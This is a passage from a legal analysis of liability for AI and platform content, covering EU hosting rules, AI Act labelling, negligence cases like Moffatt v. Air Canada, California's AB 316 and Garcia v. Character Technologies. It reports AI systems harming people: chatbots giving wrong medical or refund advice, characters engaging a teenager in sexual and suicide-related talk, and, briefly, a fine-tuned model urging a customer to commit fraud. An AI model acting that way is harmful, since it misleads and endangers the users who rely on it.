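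Plaintiffs in other cases avoid Section 230 by attacking features such as endless scrolling as defects in the design of the product.

### Neutral and active hosts in Europe

EU law protects hosts less than Section 230 does. A company that stores information for its users is not liable for it as long as the company doesn't know the information is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. A company that would be safe under Section 230 can lose its protection in Europe after a sufficiently clear notice. It can also lose that protection before any notice if its role was active rather than neutral.

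The Court of Justice applied this test to an online marketplace in *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), where L'Oréal complained that sellers on eBay were infringing its trademarks. The Court held that a marketplace that helps sellers by optimizing the presentation of their offers, or by promoting them, plays an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over those offers. It then can't rely on the exemption for that material. But eBay did not take on an active role merely by storing offers, setting the terms of its service, charging for it and giving customers general information.

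In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court narrowed the meaning of "optimizing the presentation", which could otherwise cover almost any modern platform. The case concerned copyright-infringing uploads to a video platform and a file-hosting service. YouTube automatically indexes videos, offers a search function and recommends videos based on users' profiles or preferences. The Court held that this was not enough to show specific knowledge of illegal videos. It also held that YouTube did not take on an active role by running software to detect copyright infringements, so European law avoids the result of the *Prodigy* case on this point.

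The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, keeps this system. Article 6 contains the exemption for hosts, and the neutral-or-active test is in recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. The recital contrasts merely technical and automatic processing with a role that gives the provider knowledge or control. Under Article 7, a company does not lose the exemption just because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post.

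These rules would probably divide the three tools in *Bouck* differently. Flexible Format and Dynamic Creative improve the presentation of a customer's advertisement, which is close to the assistance described in *L'Oréal*. Meta would reply, with support from the *YouTube* ruling, that it doesn't know what the advertisement says because the process is automatic. The argument about neutrality hardly matters for text written by Advantage+ Creative, because the exemption covers only information that a user has provided. Consistent with this, the Munich court treated AI Overviews as Google's own statements. A news pipeline that collects articles from websites without being asked to store them will struggle to qualify as a host, even when it copies them word for word.

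### Russmedia

On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice limited the exemption in another way. In 2018 someone had posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site run by Russmedia. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other sites had already copied it. She sued Russmedia, partly under data protection law.

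Removal within an hour would normally be enough to keep a host's exemption. But the Court held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning that it helped decide why and how the data was used. The Court based this on how Russmedia had set up its service. Russmedia's terms of use reserved the right to copy, modify and pass on advertisements for its own purposes, it decided how they were presented and classified, and it let people post anonymously. Russmedia didn't need to know about this advertisement to be a controller of the data in it.

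Before publishing an advertisement, a marketplace in that position must identify whether it contains sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, the marketplace must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that person's explicit consent or another legal ground. It must also take security measures against copying. The Court held that the hosting exemption does not excuse a company from these duties, and it did not regard them as general monitoring. Advocate General Szpunar had advised the Court to take an approach that would not have required the marketplace to check advertisements in advance.

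The ruling applied the older E-Commerce Directive, but the Digital Services Act also leaves data protection law intact, so the reasoning probably applies under that act too. The ruling does not make Russmedia the author of the advertisement, and it would not help a company whose products a user had falsely criticized, since data protection law covers only people. Its effect on social networks is less certain, because they process far more posts and their terms differ. For a site that publishes personal advertisements automatically, removing an advertisement quickly after a complaint is no longer enough.

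## Editorial responsibility and human review in media law

Russmedia had to answer for an advertisement it did not write because of how it had set up its site. European media regulation also puts duties on organizations that select material and arrange it for the public, even if they did not write it.

### The definitions

The European Union's *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2010) governs television and on-demand video. It defines editorial responsibility as "effective control" over both the selection of programmes and their organisation, in a schedule for television or a catalogue for on-demand services. The directive does not define "effective", but the word suggests control that works in practice and not only on paper.

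Under the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, a provider has editorial responsibility only if it controls both the selection and the organisation of content. A video-sharing platform, as the directive defines it, determines how videos are organised, "including by automatic means or algorithms", but does not have editorial responsibility for them because its users decide what to upload.

The definition also separates editorial responsibility from liability. A broadcaster with editorial responsibility must follow the rules for broadcasters, but national law decides whether it owes damages for a false statement.

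The European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) extends almost the same definition to radio and the press. An organization must exercise the control to provide a media service. This is a professional service whose main purpose, or the main purpose of a separable part of it, is to offer programmes or press publications to the public, which excludes corporate communications. According to recital 11, large platforms generally organise content without exercising editorial responsibility, but a platform that takes editorial control of one section can be a media service provider for that section.

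### Who selects when software selects

An editor who picks each story and its place on the page clearly has editorial responsibility. This is true whether a person or a model wrote the story, because the definition does not depend on authorship.

Suppose the editor instead writes rules to publish every new lawsuit against a listed company and put the largest claims at the top. The editor doesn't know what tomorrow's stories will be, but the rules determine both selection and order. This is probably still effective control, since nobody else chooses what the site publishes. The definition of editorial responsibility does not mention "editorial decisions", which both laws define as decisions taken regularly, as part of day-to-day operation. So an editor could still have editorial responsibility through a rule that nobody has changed for two years, even though that is hardly a regular decision.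 In the directive, the term "editorial decision" mainly helps to decide which country regulates a service, based on where it has its head office, takes its editorial decisions and employs its programme staff. A video channel with no daily decisions and hardly any staff would be hard to assign to a country.

The hardest case is an outlet whose software learns from audience data which subjects to cover and what to put first. The company chose the goal and the sources and can replace the software, but it may be unable to explain why a particular story appeared. The power to change the software can't be enough to establish editorial responsibility, because X has that power over its feed too. A better distinction is that X's users decide to post there, whereas nobody outside an automated news site decides to publish on it. If the company did not have editorial responsibility, nobody would, and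 any outlet could escape media regulation by having software select its stories based on clicks. The definitions do not settle the point, and *Moody* similarly left open how the First Amendment treats feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

### Which texts need a label

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these conditions but do not bind the courts. "Published" means available to a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated readers. "Public interest" is broad and includes politics, health, consumer safety and economic developments that people may want to debate.

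The rule therefore applies well beyond the press. The Commission's examples of what it covers include an AI summary of a newspaper's own article about a town council, and AI-altered investor reports on a listed company's website. It does not cover novels, most product descriptions or advice to a single client. It also does not cover a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. By that reasoning, it may not cover an AI Overview either, even if thousands of people receive nearly the same text.

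The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act on 27 July, postponed several other deadlines, but Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) notes that the core transparency duties kept their date. Within Article 50, the Omnibus delayed only the requirement that providers add machine-readable marks to AI output, until 2 December for systems already on the market. A text that AI generated in July needs a label only if the deployer published it on or after 2 August.

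Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Under the European Union's Omnibus, national authorities supervise most deployers. The EU's AI Office supervises deployers only for certain systems, and only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group.

### The exemption for reviewed text

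A deployer can leave out the label if the text has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

According to the European Commission, human review means that people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the text's substance and, at a minimum, check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority in practice to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, a quick sign-off, a written policy and checks by other software do not qualify. If AI changes the substance after the editor has approved it, the exemption from labelling no longer applies. Articles that a pipeline rewrites for different audiences after approval would therefore need a second review or a label.

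An editor who writes selection rules can therefore have editorial responsibility without qualifying for the exemption. The Commission's reading fits the Act better than the argument, which a company might make, that "editorial control" is an alternative to human review and includes control through rules. The text itself must have undergone the process, and someone who writes a rule before the text exists has not examined the text. For the same reason, a site that checks every twentieth article can claim the exemption only for the articles it checked.

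A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, describes how deployers can show they meet these conditions. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that signatories commit to a policy for review or editorial control before publication, and that media service providers can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must record the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the staff and procedures they use for review. They do not have to document the review of each text, so a regulator can learn from these records how many editors a site employs but not whether any of them read a particular article.

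Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as adequate for demonstrating compliance. Signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance, but deployers that don't sign have to show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

### Naming who is responsible

To use the exemption, a deployer should also publish the identity and contact details of the person, company or office with editorial responsibility, for example in its website's legal notice. Anyone harmed by an unlabelled article then knows whom to contact and perhaps whom to sue.

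The notice may also matter in court. Media law separates editorial responsibility from liability, but the Commission says the responsible person under Article 50(4) holds "ultimate legal responsibility" for the publication. In Germany, a company that visibly accepts responsibility for other people's content adopts it as its own. A company that has published such a notice would find it hard to argue that an article on its site is somebody else's.

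An organization that labels the article instead avoids the notice but can still be liable, because Article 50(4) does not affect other laws. In the Munich case, the heading "overview with AI" did not protect Google from liability.

The European Union's Media Freedom Act gives news companies a further reason to review AI-generated text. Article 18 requires very large platforms to let media service providers declare, among other things, that they do not offer AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. Before suspending or restricting content from a provider that has made this declaration for breaking its terms, a platform must normally give reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply. A site that publishes unreviewed AI stories can't truthfully make the declaration, even if it labels them all as AI-generated.

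### The opinion for the German media authorities

*Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (Oster and Busch, 2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Germany's state media authorities, concludes that AI search answers are normally the provider's own content. This is clearest for invented claims, which have no other author, but it also applies to summaries of real sources. If software turns a scholar's article into bullet points, the scholar did not write those points and might disagree with them. The opinion makes an exception where users can clearly recognize other people's content, such as a marked quotation.

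The opinion thus goes further than the Munich judgment, which gave most weight to invented claims, and contradicts the Berlin judgment. The example of the scholar does not quite prove the point, because when a newspaper reports in its own words what a witness said, the accusation still comes from the witness. Whether the operator has made the claim its own should depend partly on whether the summary attributes it to the source.

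Oster and Busch also cite a first-instance judgment by the Kiel Regional Court about false business information. The operator argued that it had taken no part in the automatic process. The court rejected this argument because the operator had deliberately chosen to answer users' queries with AI.

If an AI search engine's answers are the provider's own content, the EU's hosting exemption does not cover them. German transparency rules for intermediaries still apply to the links beside an answer, because those links lead to other people's content. Oster and Busch recommend a separate category for AI search engines in German media law, with duties to name and link sources, disclose how the service selects and ranks them, and not discriminate against journalism. They also consider the AI Act's rule on published text badly drafted and want the EU to clarify how it applies to AI search.

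Grünecker cites the code of practice in support of the Berlin approach, because the code does not treat AI providers as having authored everything their models generate. This is weak evidence, since the code covers marking and labelling and does not establish who is liable for a false statement.

German law already regulates automated journalism through general rules. Under the Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement between the German states, a website with journalistic and editorial content must name a responsible person who lives in Germany and can face criminal prosecution there. Commercial news sites must check news for content, origin and truth before distributing it, with the care that the circumstances require. The treaty does not expressly require a human to do the checking. A label does not replace the check, so a site could comply with Article 50(4) by labelling unchecked news and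 still break the German rule. The treaty also requires people who post automatically on social networks to disclose the automation if the account looks like a human user's.

### Whether nominal review should count

Under the Commission's guidelines, clicking "approve" on every article does not count as review. In practice, this may be hard to distinguish from actual review, because the code doesn't require a record for each article.

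An editor's workload can sometimes show that the review was inadequate. An editor who approves 400 stories in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, while Frederick Riehl needed up to an hour and a half to disprove ChatGPT's accusation against Mark Walters.

Giving editors more time would not solve the whole problem. In aviation and medical experiments, people working with a usually reliable automated aid tended to check it less and to miss faults they would otherwise have noticed, an effect psychologists call automation bias. The participants were reading instruments or making diagnoses, so we cannot infer from the results what share of errors an editor would catch in AI-written news. Editors also have to catch false sentences that can read as smoothly as true ones. An editor who reads only for plausibility would probably miss many unsupported claims of the kind Oumi found in otherwise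 correct AI Overviews, because finding them requires opening the sources.

Even serious review lets some errors through. If a pipeline produces 200 false accusations in 10,000 stories and its editors catch 60% of them, the site still publishes 80, and it may do so without a label. A deployer can estimate its editors' catch rate by adding stories with known errors to their queue. If they catch 30 of 50, the true rate is probably between about 45% and 75%. Neither the guidelines nor the code requires such a test.

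There are two reasonable arguments for accepting nominal review. First, someone who has to answer publicly for a text has a reason to be careful with it, whatever the review procedure. Second, a regulator that judges how attentively editors read comes close to supervising the press, and the Media Freedom Act forbids states from interfering in editorial decisions.

The first argument is weak when the named person is responsible for far more text than anyone could check. The second is more serious, but a regulator can detect nominal review without judging individual stories. It can compare the number of stories with the hours editors worked, and ask how many texts they changed or rejected. If regulators accepted a 72-second approval, readers would get neither a proper check nor a warning. A company that can't afford to check its stories can still comply with Article 50(4) by labelling them.

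## The duty of care in setting up and supervising a system

Publishing an unchecked story may be careless even if it is labeled. Negligence law covers such carelessness and also applies beyond published text, for example to bad medical advice or a wrong refund policy.

### Duty, breach, causation and harm

Two lawsuits against OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court illustrate the four elements of negligence. The facts below are the plaintiffs' allegations.

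Scott Winters, a pastor, sued on 21 July 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, he says that relying on ChatGPT for advice about chronic health problems led to a near-fatal blood clot in his lungs. A woman suing as Jane Doe filed her case on 9 April 2026. According to her lawyers' request for an emergency order, Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

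The plaintiff must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. This is easier for Winters, who was a paying user. Doe was not using ChatGPT, so she relies on a California rule that people must not expose others to an unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable conduct.

*Breach* means failing to take reasonable care, and most choices about a pipeline are relevant to it. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Winters alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing, and that its short notice telling users to check important information was no substitute for a clear warning about medical advice. He also argues for automatic stops, saying that OpenAI's software already refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics and could have ended dangerous medical conversations too.

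Doe's case depends more on monitoring and complaints. In August 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and OpenAI disabled it. The company rejected his appeal, then restored the account the next day. In November, Doe reported him by name. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she saw no further action. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

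If these allegations are true, Doe has the stronger argument on breach, because OpenAI had specific warnings about one user and could easily have kept him out. Winters, by contrast, has to show that the design of a product with a vast number of users was unreasonable.

Winters also asks the court to presume that OpenAI was careless. California courts do this if the defendant broke a statute and thereby caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. He cites the ban on practising medicine without a licence, but applying it would require the court to treat ChatGPT's answers as OpenAI's own practice of medicine. He also cites a rule against AI systems implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice, but it took effect on 1 January 2026, after the 2025 conversations he complains about.

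*Causation* requires that the breach contributed substantially to the harm and that harm of this kind was foreseeable. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, gives the example of a company that skips tests of how its navigation software handles construction zones. A car using the software accelerates at an unmarked road closure and hits a pedestrian. The developer could not have predicted that specific accident, but it could have predicted that cars would meet closed roads. Negligence law generally requires only this general kind of foresight, which measured error rates can provide.

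Causation is harder for Doe, because her former boyfriend might have harassed her without ChatGPT or with another chatbot.

The last element is *harm*. Physical injury and damage to property clearly count, but courts are more cautious about claims for lost money alone.

### Is a precaution worth its cost?

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal appeals case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (*L*). Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it is more useful to compare a precaution's burden with the expected harm it would avoid.

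Take an invented pipeline that publishes 10,000 company profiles a month. Half a percent of them, or 50, contain a damaging falsehood that costs somebody $2,000 on average, for a total of $100,000. Human review would cost $3 a profile and catch 80% of the falsehoods. It would therefore cost $30,000 and avoid $80,000 of harm, so leaving it out looks careless. The answer changes with the error rate:

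| Error rate | False profiles a month | Harm avoided by review | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5 | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | $16,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.2% | 20 | $32,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.5% | 50 | $80,000 | $30,000 |

The two sides are equal at an error rate of 0.1875%, or about 19 false profiles a month. A company that switches to a more accurate model could therefore stop reviewing every profile without being careless, provided it has measured the new rate.

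The value of review also depends on the share of falsehoods editors catch. A $3 review by an editor who earns $30 an hour lasts six minutes, and the editor may not catch 80% of the falsehoods in that time. But at the original error rate, review is worth its cost as long as editors catch more than 30%.

Reviewing every profile may still not be the right precaution. Suppose software can pick out the 2,000 profiles that mention lawsuits, debts or investigations, and these contain 45 of the 50 falsehoods. Reviewing them costs $6,000 and avoids $72,000 of harm, while reviewing the other 8,000 costs $24,000 and avoids only $8,000. On these figures, a reasonable company would review the first group and publish the rest unread. About 14 false profiles would still be published each month, and the people they harmed would lose a negligence claim because the company had taken reasonable care.

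The formula leaves out how the harm is distributed. The average of $2,000 would be the same if 49 falsehoods did no harm and one cost a small business $100,000. It also leaves out who bears the losses. The company saves the cost of review, while the losses fall on strangers who gain nothing from the pipeline. Humiliation and bodily injury have no market price. Judges rarely ask jurors to do this arithmetic and usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. The formula is probably most useful to a company before launch, because it shows which figures the company needs to measure.

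### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known negligence decision about a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body. The tribunal decided the case on written submissions on 14 February 2024.

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

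The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's description of what Air Canada's argument amounted to, though news reports and two California legislative analyses present it as the airline's own. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

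Even with the chatbot's statements attributed to Air Canada, Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that the correct information was on another page of its website, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

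He awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

Rivers did not identify a precaution that Air Canada should have taken. In *Walters*, the lack of evidence of such a precaution helped OpenAI win. The different result is defensible, because an airline knows its own refund policy and can easily compare a chatbot's answers with it, while ChatGPT answers questions about almost anything. Even so, Rivers's reasoning comes close to making a company liable for any wrong answer about its services.

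Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the tribunal's ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal's rulings don't bind the courts. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. It may be an even smaller step, because the chatbot may have just been repeating a badly written script. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

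### California's AB 316

California legislators cited *Moffatt* when they passed Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as California Civil Code section 1714.46. The law bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, so it includes ranking software as well as chatbots.

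As introduced, AB 316 covered only those who had "developed or used" AI, according to LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*. The enacted version also covers those who modified it. Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* reads the three verbs as covering the whole supply chain, from the developer of the underlying model to the company that deploys the product. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *AB 316* (2025) notes that "used" can include an employer whose AI tool discriminates against applicants. The word is also broad enough to cover a private person who gives an AI agent a personal task.

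The statute expressly allows defendants to raise other defences and to present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and whether another "person or entity" was also at fault. Under that wording, a deployer can blame the developer but can't ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the software, which is neither a person nor an entity.

The sponsors of AB 316 argued that AI has no bank account or insurance, so blaming it would leave injured people without compensation. *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the sponsors, compares a defendant who blames AI to a negligent dog owner who blames the dog. The comparison is imperfect because California holds owners liable for dog bites even when they were not negligent, and AB 316 does not create that kind of liability for AI.

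TechNet, a technology industry group, said it feared strict liability and argued that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected that legislators were deciding what defendants could not argue before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), however, said that the bill did not change the basis for liability and removed only a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) added that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims.

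TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce then made a narrower and better objection, that courts might exclude any evidence about how the AI had behaved. The Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The Assembly approved the amended bill 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

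The California State Assembly analysis of the final version still describes the bill as meant to rule out the argument that an AI "acted unforeseeably", but the amended text allows evidence on foreseeability. The text should prevail. Under it, a company can't defend itself by arguing that the model made the decision, but it can argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the behaviour. Suppose a firm fine-tuned a model on flawed car advice, and the model then urged a customer to commit fraud. The firm could plausibly have called this unforeseeable before researchers published work on emergent misalignment in 2025, but it would struggle to do so now.

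AB 316 therefore does little to help a plaintiff who can't identify a careless human choice. It mainly shifts the dispute to the company's conduct, and Baker Botts advises that records of testing, monitoring and human oversight then become important evidence.

Plaintiffs have little reason to cite the statute until a defendant blames the AI. Doe's application doesn't mention it and relies on what OpenAI did with the account. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases over psychological harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT. An order of the California Superior Court (2026) halted challenges to those complaints until a judge was assigned, which delayed one early opportunity for OpenAI to argue that the AI was to blame. The statute doesn't specify whether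 it applies to harm before 2026, which could matter for Winters.

### Utah's narrower rule

Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, a business accused of breaking the consumer protection laws that a state agency enforces can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act.

The Utah rule covers only generative AI and those consumer laws, whereas AB 316 also covers other kinds of AI and applies to civil claims generally. But the Utah rule may be stronger where it applies. If a consumer law prohibits a false statement regardless of fault, a business that can't blame its chatbot has few other defenses. A California negligence defendant can still win by showing that it took reasonable care.

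### Losses of money alone

Moffatt lost only money, which often defeats a negligence claim. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak from a gas storage site drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover purely financial losses in negligence. Courts limit these claims because one careless act can cost a huge number of people money, and there is no obvious way to decide which of them should recover it.

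False information is a partial exception. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), a case about a company's auditors, the same court allowed negligent misrepresentation claims only by people the auditors had intended to influence. Moffatt would probably satisfy such a test, because the chatbot was answering a customer about a purchase.

In the hypothetical case of the profile service, a subscriber who pays for the profiles and loses money by relying on one has a reasonable claim, unless the contract excludes it. Someone who finds the same profile through a search engine has a much weaker claim. The company described in the profile would normally have to sue for defamation and meet that law's requirements, because it was the company's customers who relied on the profile.

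These limits reduce the incentive to take care. Full review would avoid $80,000 of harm a month, but if only 30% of that harm fell on people who could recover damages, review would save the service $24,000. A service that considered only its own costs would not spend $30,000 on review, even though omitting it fails Hand's test.

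## When a design choice is a product defect

Lawsuits over chatbots and social networks now often include claims of both negligence, which concerns what a company's people did, and product liability, which concerns the thing they made. A design defect is a flaw in the design of a whole product line, rather than a fault in one item.

Plaintiffs have good reasons to challenge the design instead of the words. If a user wrote the harmful words, Section 230 usually protects the American service that carried them. If the company's software wrote them, the plaintiff may have to prove the company was at fault for a sentence none of its employees read, and the company may claim free-speech protection. But employees certainly chose the design, and they usually left test results and emails about it. Because all users get much the same design, one verdict can affect thousands of other claims.

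The plaintiff then has to prove different things: that the software is a product, that its design was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. Product liability mostly covers injury to people and damage to property, so it offers little to someone who has lost only money or reputation.

### Two tests for a defective design

Most American states started from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which makes a commercial seller strictly liable for a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Restatement as a summary of the law in 1965. Courts have since developed two tests for deciding whether a design is defective.

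Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. This works well for a kettle whose handle falls off. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases where jurors know from everyday experience what to expect, which excludes how a car's wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision. Jurors may know what to expect of an endless feed, but they have less experience to draw on when a chatbot has played the same character for ten months.

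Under the *risk-utility* test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The version that the *Restatement (Third)* adopted in 1998 requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This is close to Learned Hand's test for negligence, except that the jury judges the product rather than the people who made it.

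States combine the tests differently, so the same app could be found defective in one state but not in another. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can use either test, and once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court refused to make plaintiffs prove an alternative design.

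For a pipeline, an alternative design is usually a different setting:

| Design choice | Alternative a plaintiff could propose | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking goal of predicted engagement | Give engagement less weight for minors, or stop the feed after a set time | Users would see less of what they came for |
| A persona that claims to be human | Keep the character, but have it admit to being software when a user asks | Realism is what adult users pay for |
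| No safeguard for talk of suicide | Software that detects it, interrupts and offers a crisis line | It would also interrupt fiction and harmless talk |

The last answer is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose that 200 in a million conversations involve a user in real danger. A detector catches 90% of those conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will reach 180 people who need help and interrupt about 10,000 who don't, so roughly 98% of its interruptions will be mistakes. If an interruption is a message with a phone number that the user can dismiss, the design still looks reasonable. If it locks the account, the company has a much better argument against the design.

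The alternative design must also be the same kind of product. A plaintiff who says that the company should not have offered a chatbot at all has not proposed an alternative design. The alternative must also be one that would probably have prevented this plaintiff's injury.

### Charts and mushrooms

A strict liability claim over a design fails at the outset if the thing is not a product. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas and information as products, with one well-known exception.

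In 1973 a World Airways cargo jet hit a mountain near Cold Bay, Alaska, killing all six crew members. Jeppesen, a commercial publisher, had based its chart for instrument landings there on a faulty procedure designed by the Federal Aviation Administration. Jeppesen argued that it had only republished the government's work, but in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) the Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict against it. The chart was Jeppesen's own product because the company had turned the government's text into a picture and sold it in quantity to pilots. Jeppesen was therefore strictly liable for the defect, even though the FAA had made the mistake.

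In an earlier case, *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a chart had correct data but a misleading layout. It showed the approach to Las Vegas from above and from the side. The two views appeared to have the same scale, although one covered 15 miles and the other three. The same court accepted that a chart could be defective because of its layout alone.

Two people needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms they had picked. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The court feared that strict liability would deter people from sharing ideas. It compared aeronautical charts, which it considered technical tools, to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book on how to use one. In a footnote, it added that software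 that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

The distinction is not very convincing on the facts, since someone using a mushroom encyclopedia to identify mushrooms in a wood is also using it as a tool. It makes more sense as a rule about how people use the output. A pilot follows the chart and has no chance to weigh it against other views. A pipeline that feeds drug doses into a hospital's infusion pumps is used in the same way, and under *Brocklesby* its operator could not defend itself by pointing to an error in a public database. An automated article about a lawsuit, even if it is just as wrong, is much closer to the encyclopedia.

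### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking with chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became dependent on the app within a couple of months. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google.

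On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The defendants had argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. The ruling is preliminary and takes Garcia's allegations as true.

On the first point, Conway distinguished a product from the ideas it conveys. She cited decisions holding that a video game's story was not a product, even when the plaintiffs said it had inspired a killing. She also cited a Florida trial court that treated the Lyft app as a product in a claim that it had distracted a driver, because the claim concerned the app itself rather than an idea in it. Garcia's complaint objected both to content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and to the app's design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked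 reporting mechanisms, gave users no way to exclude indecent material, and used characters with human mannerisms, including stuttering, "Uhm" and dots that imitated typing. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

She connected the design to the death by reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. Taken literally, this would turn every complaint about a chatbot's words into a design claim, because a chatbot can write only what its design permits. A plaintiff should have to show that the harm would not have happened without a particular defect, which would have been harder for Garcia. Until August 2024, for example, the app was rated for ages 12 and over, so a 14-year-old would have passed an age check that enforced the company's limit. Garcia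 would have needed to argue for a higher limit or a separate version for minors.

On free speech, Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But the defendants had mostly offered comparisons with video games and social media, without explaining why words assembled by a language model are expressive. She was therefore "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. This left open whether chatbot output is speech, and the defendants could have raised the argument again with evidence.

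Garcia's negligence claim also survived, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. Her claim that Google was liable as a component maker survived too, because she alleged that the model was built on Google's technology and that Google had played a substantial part in integrating it. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

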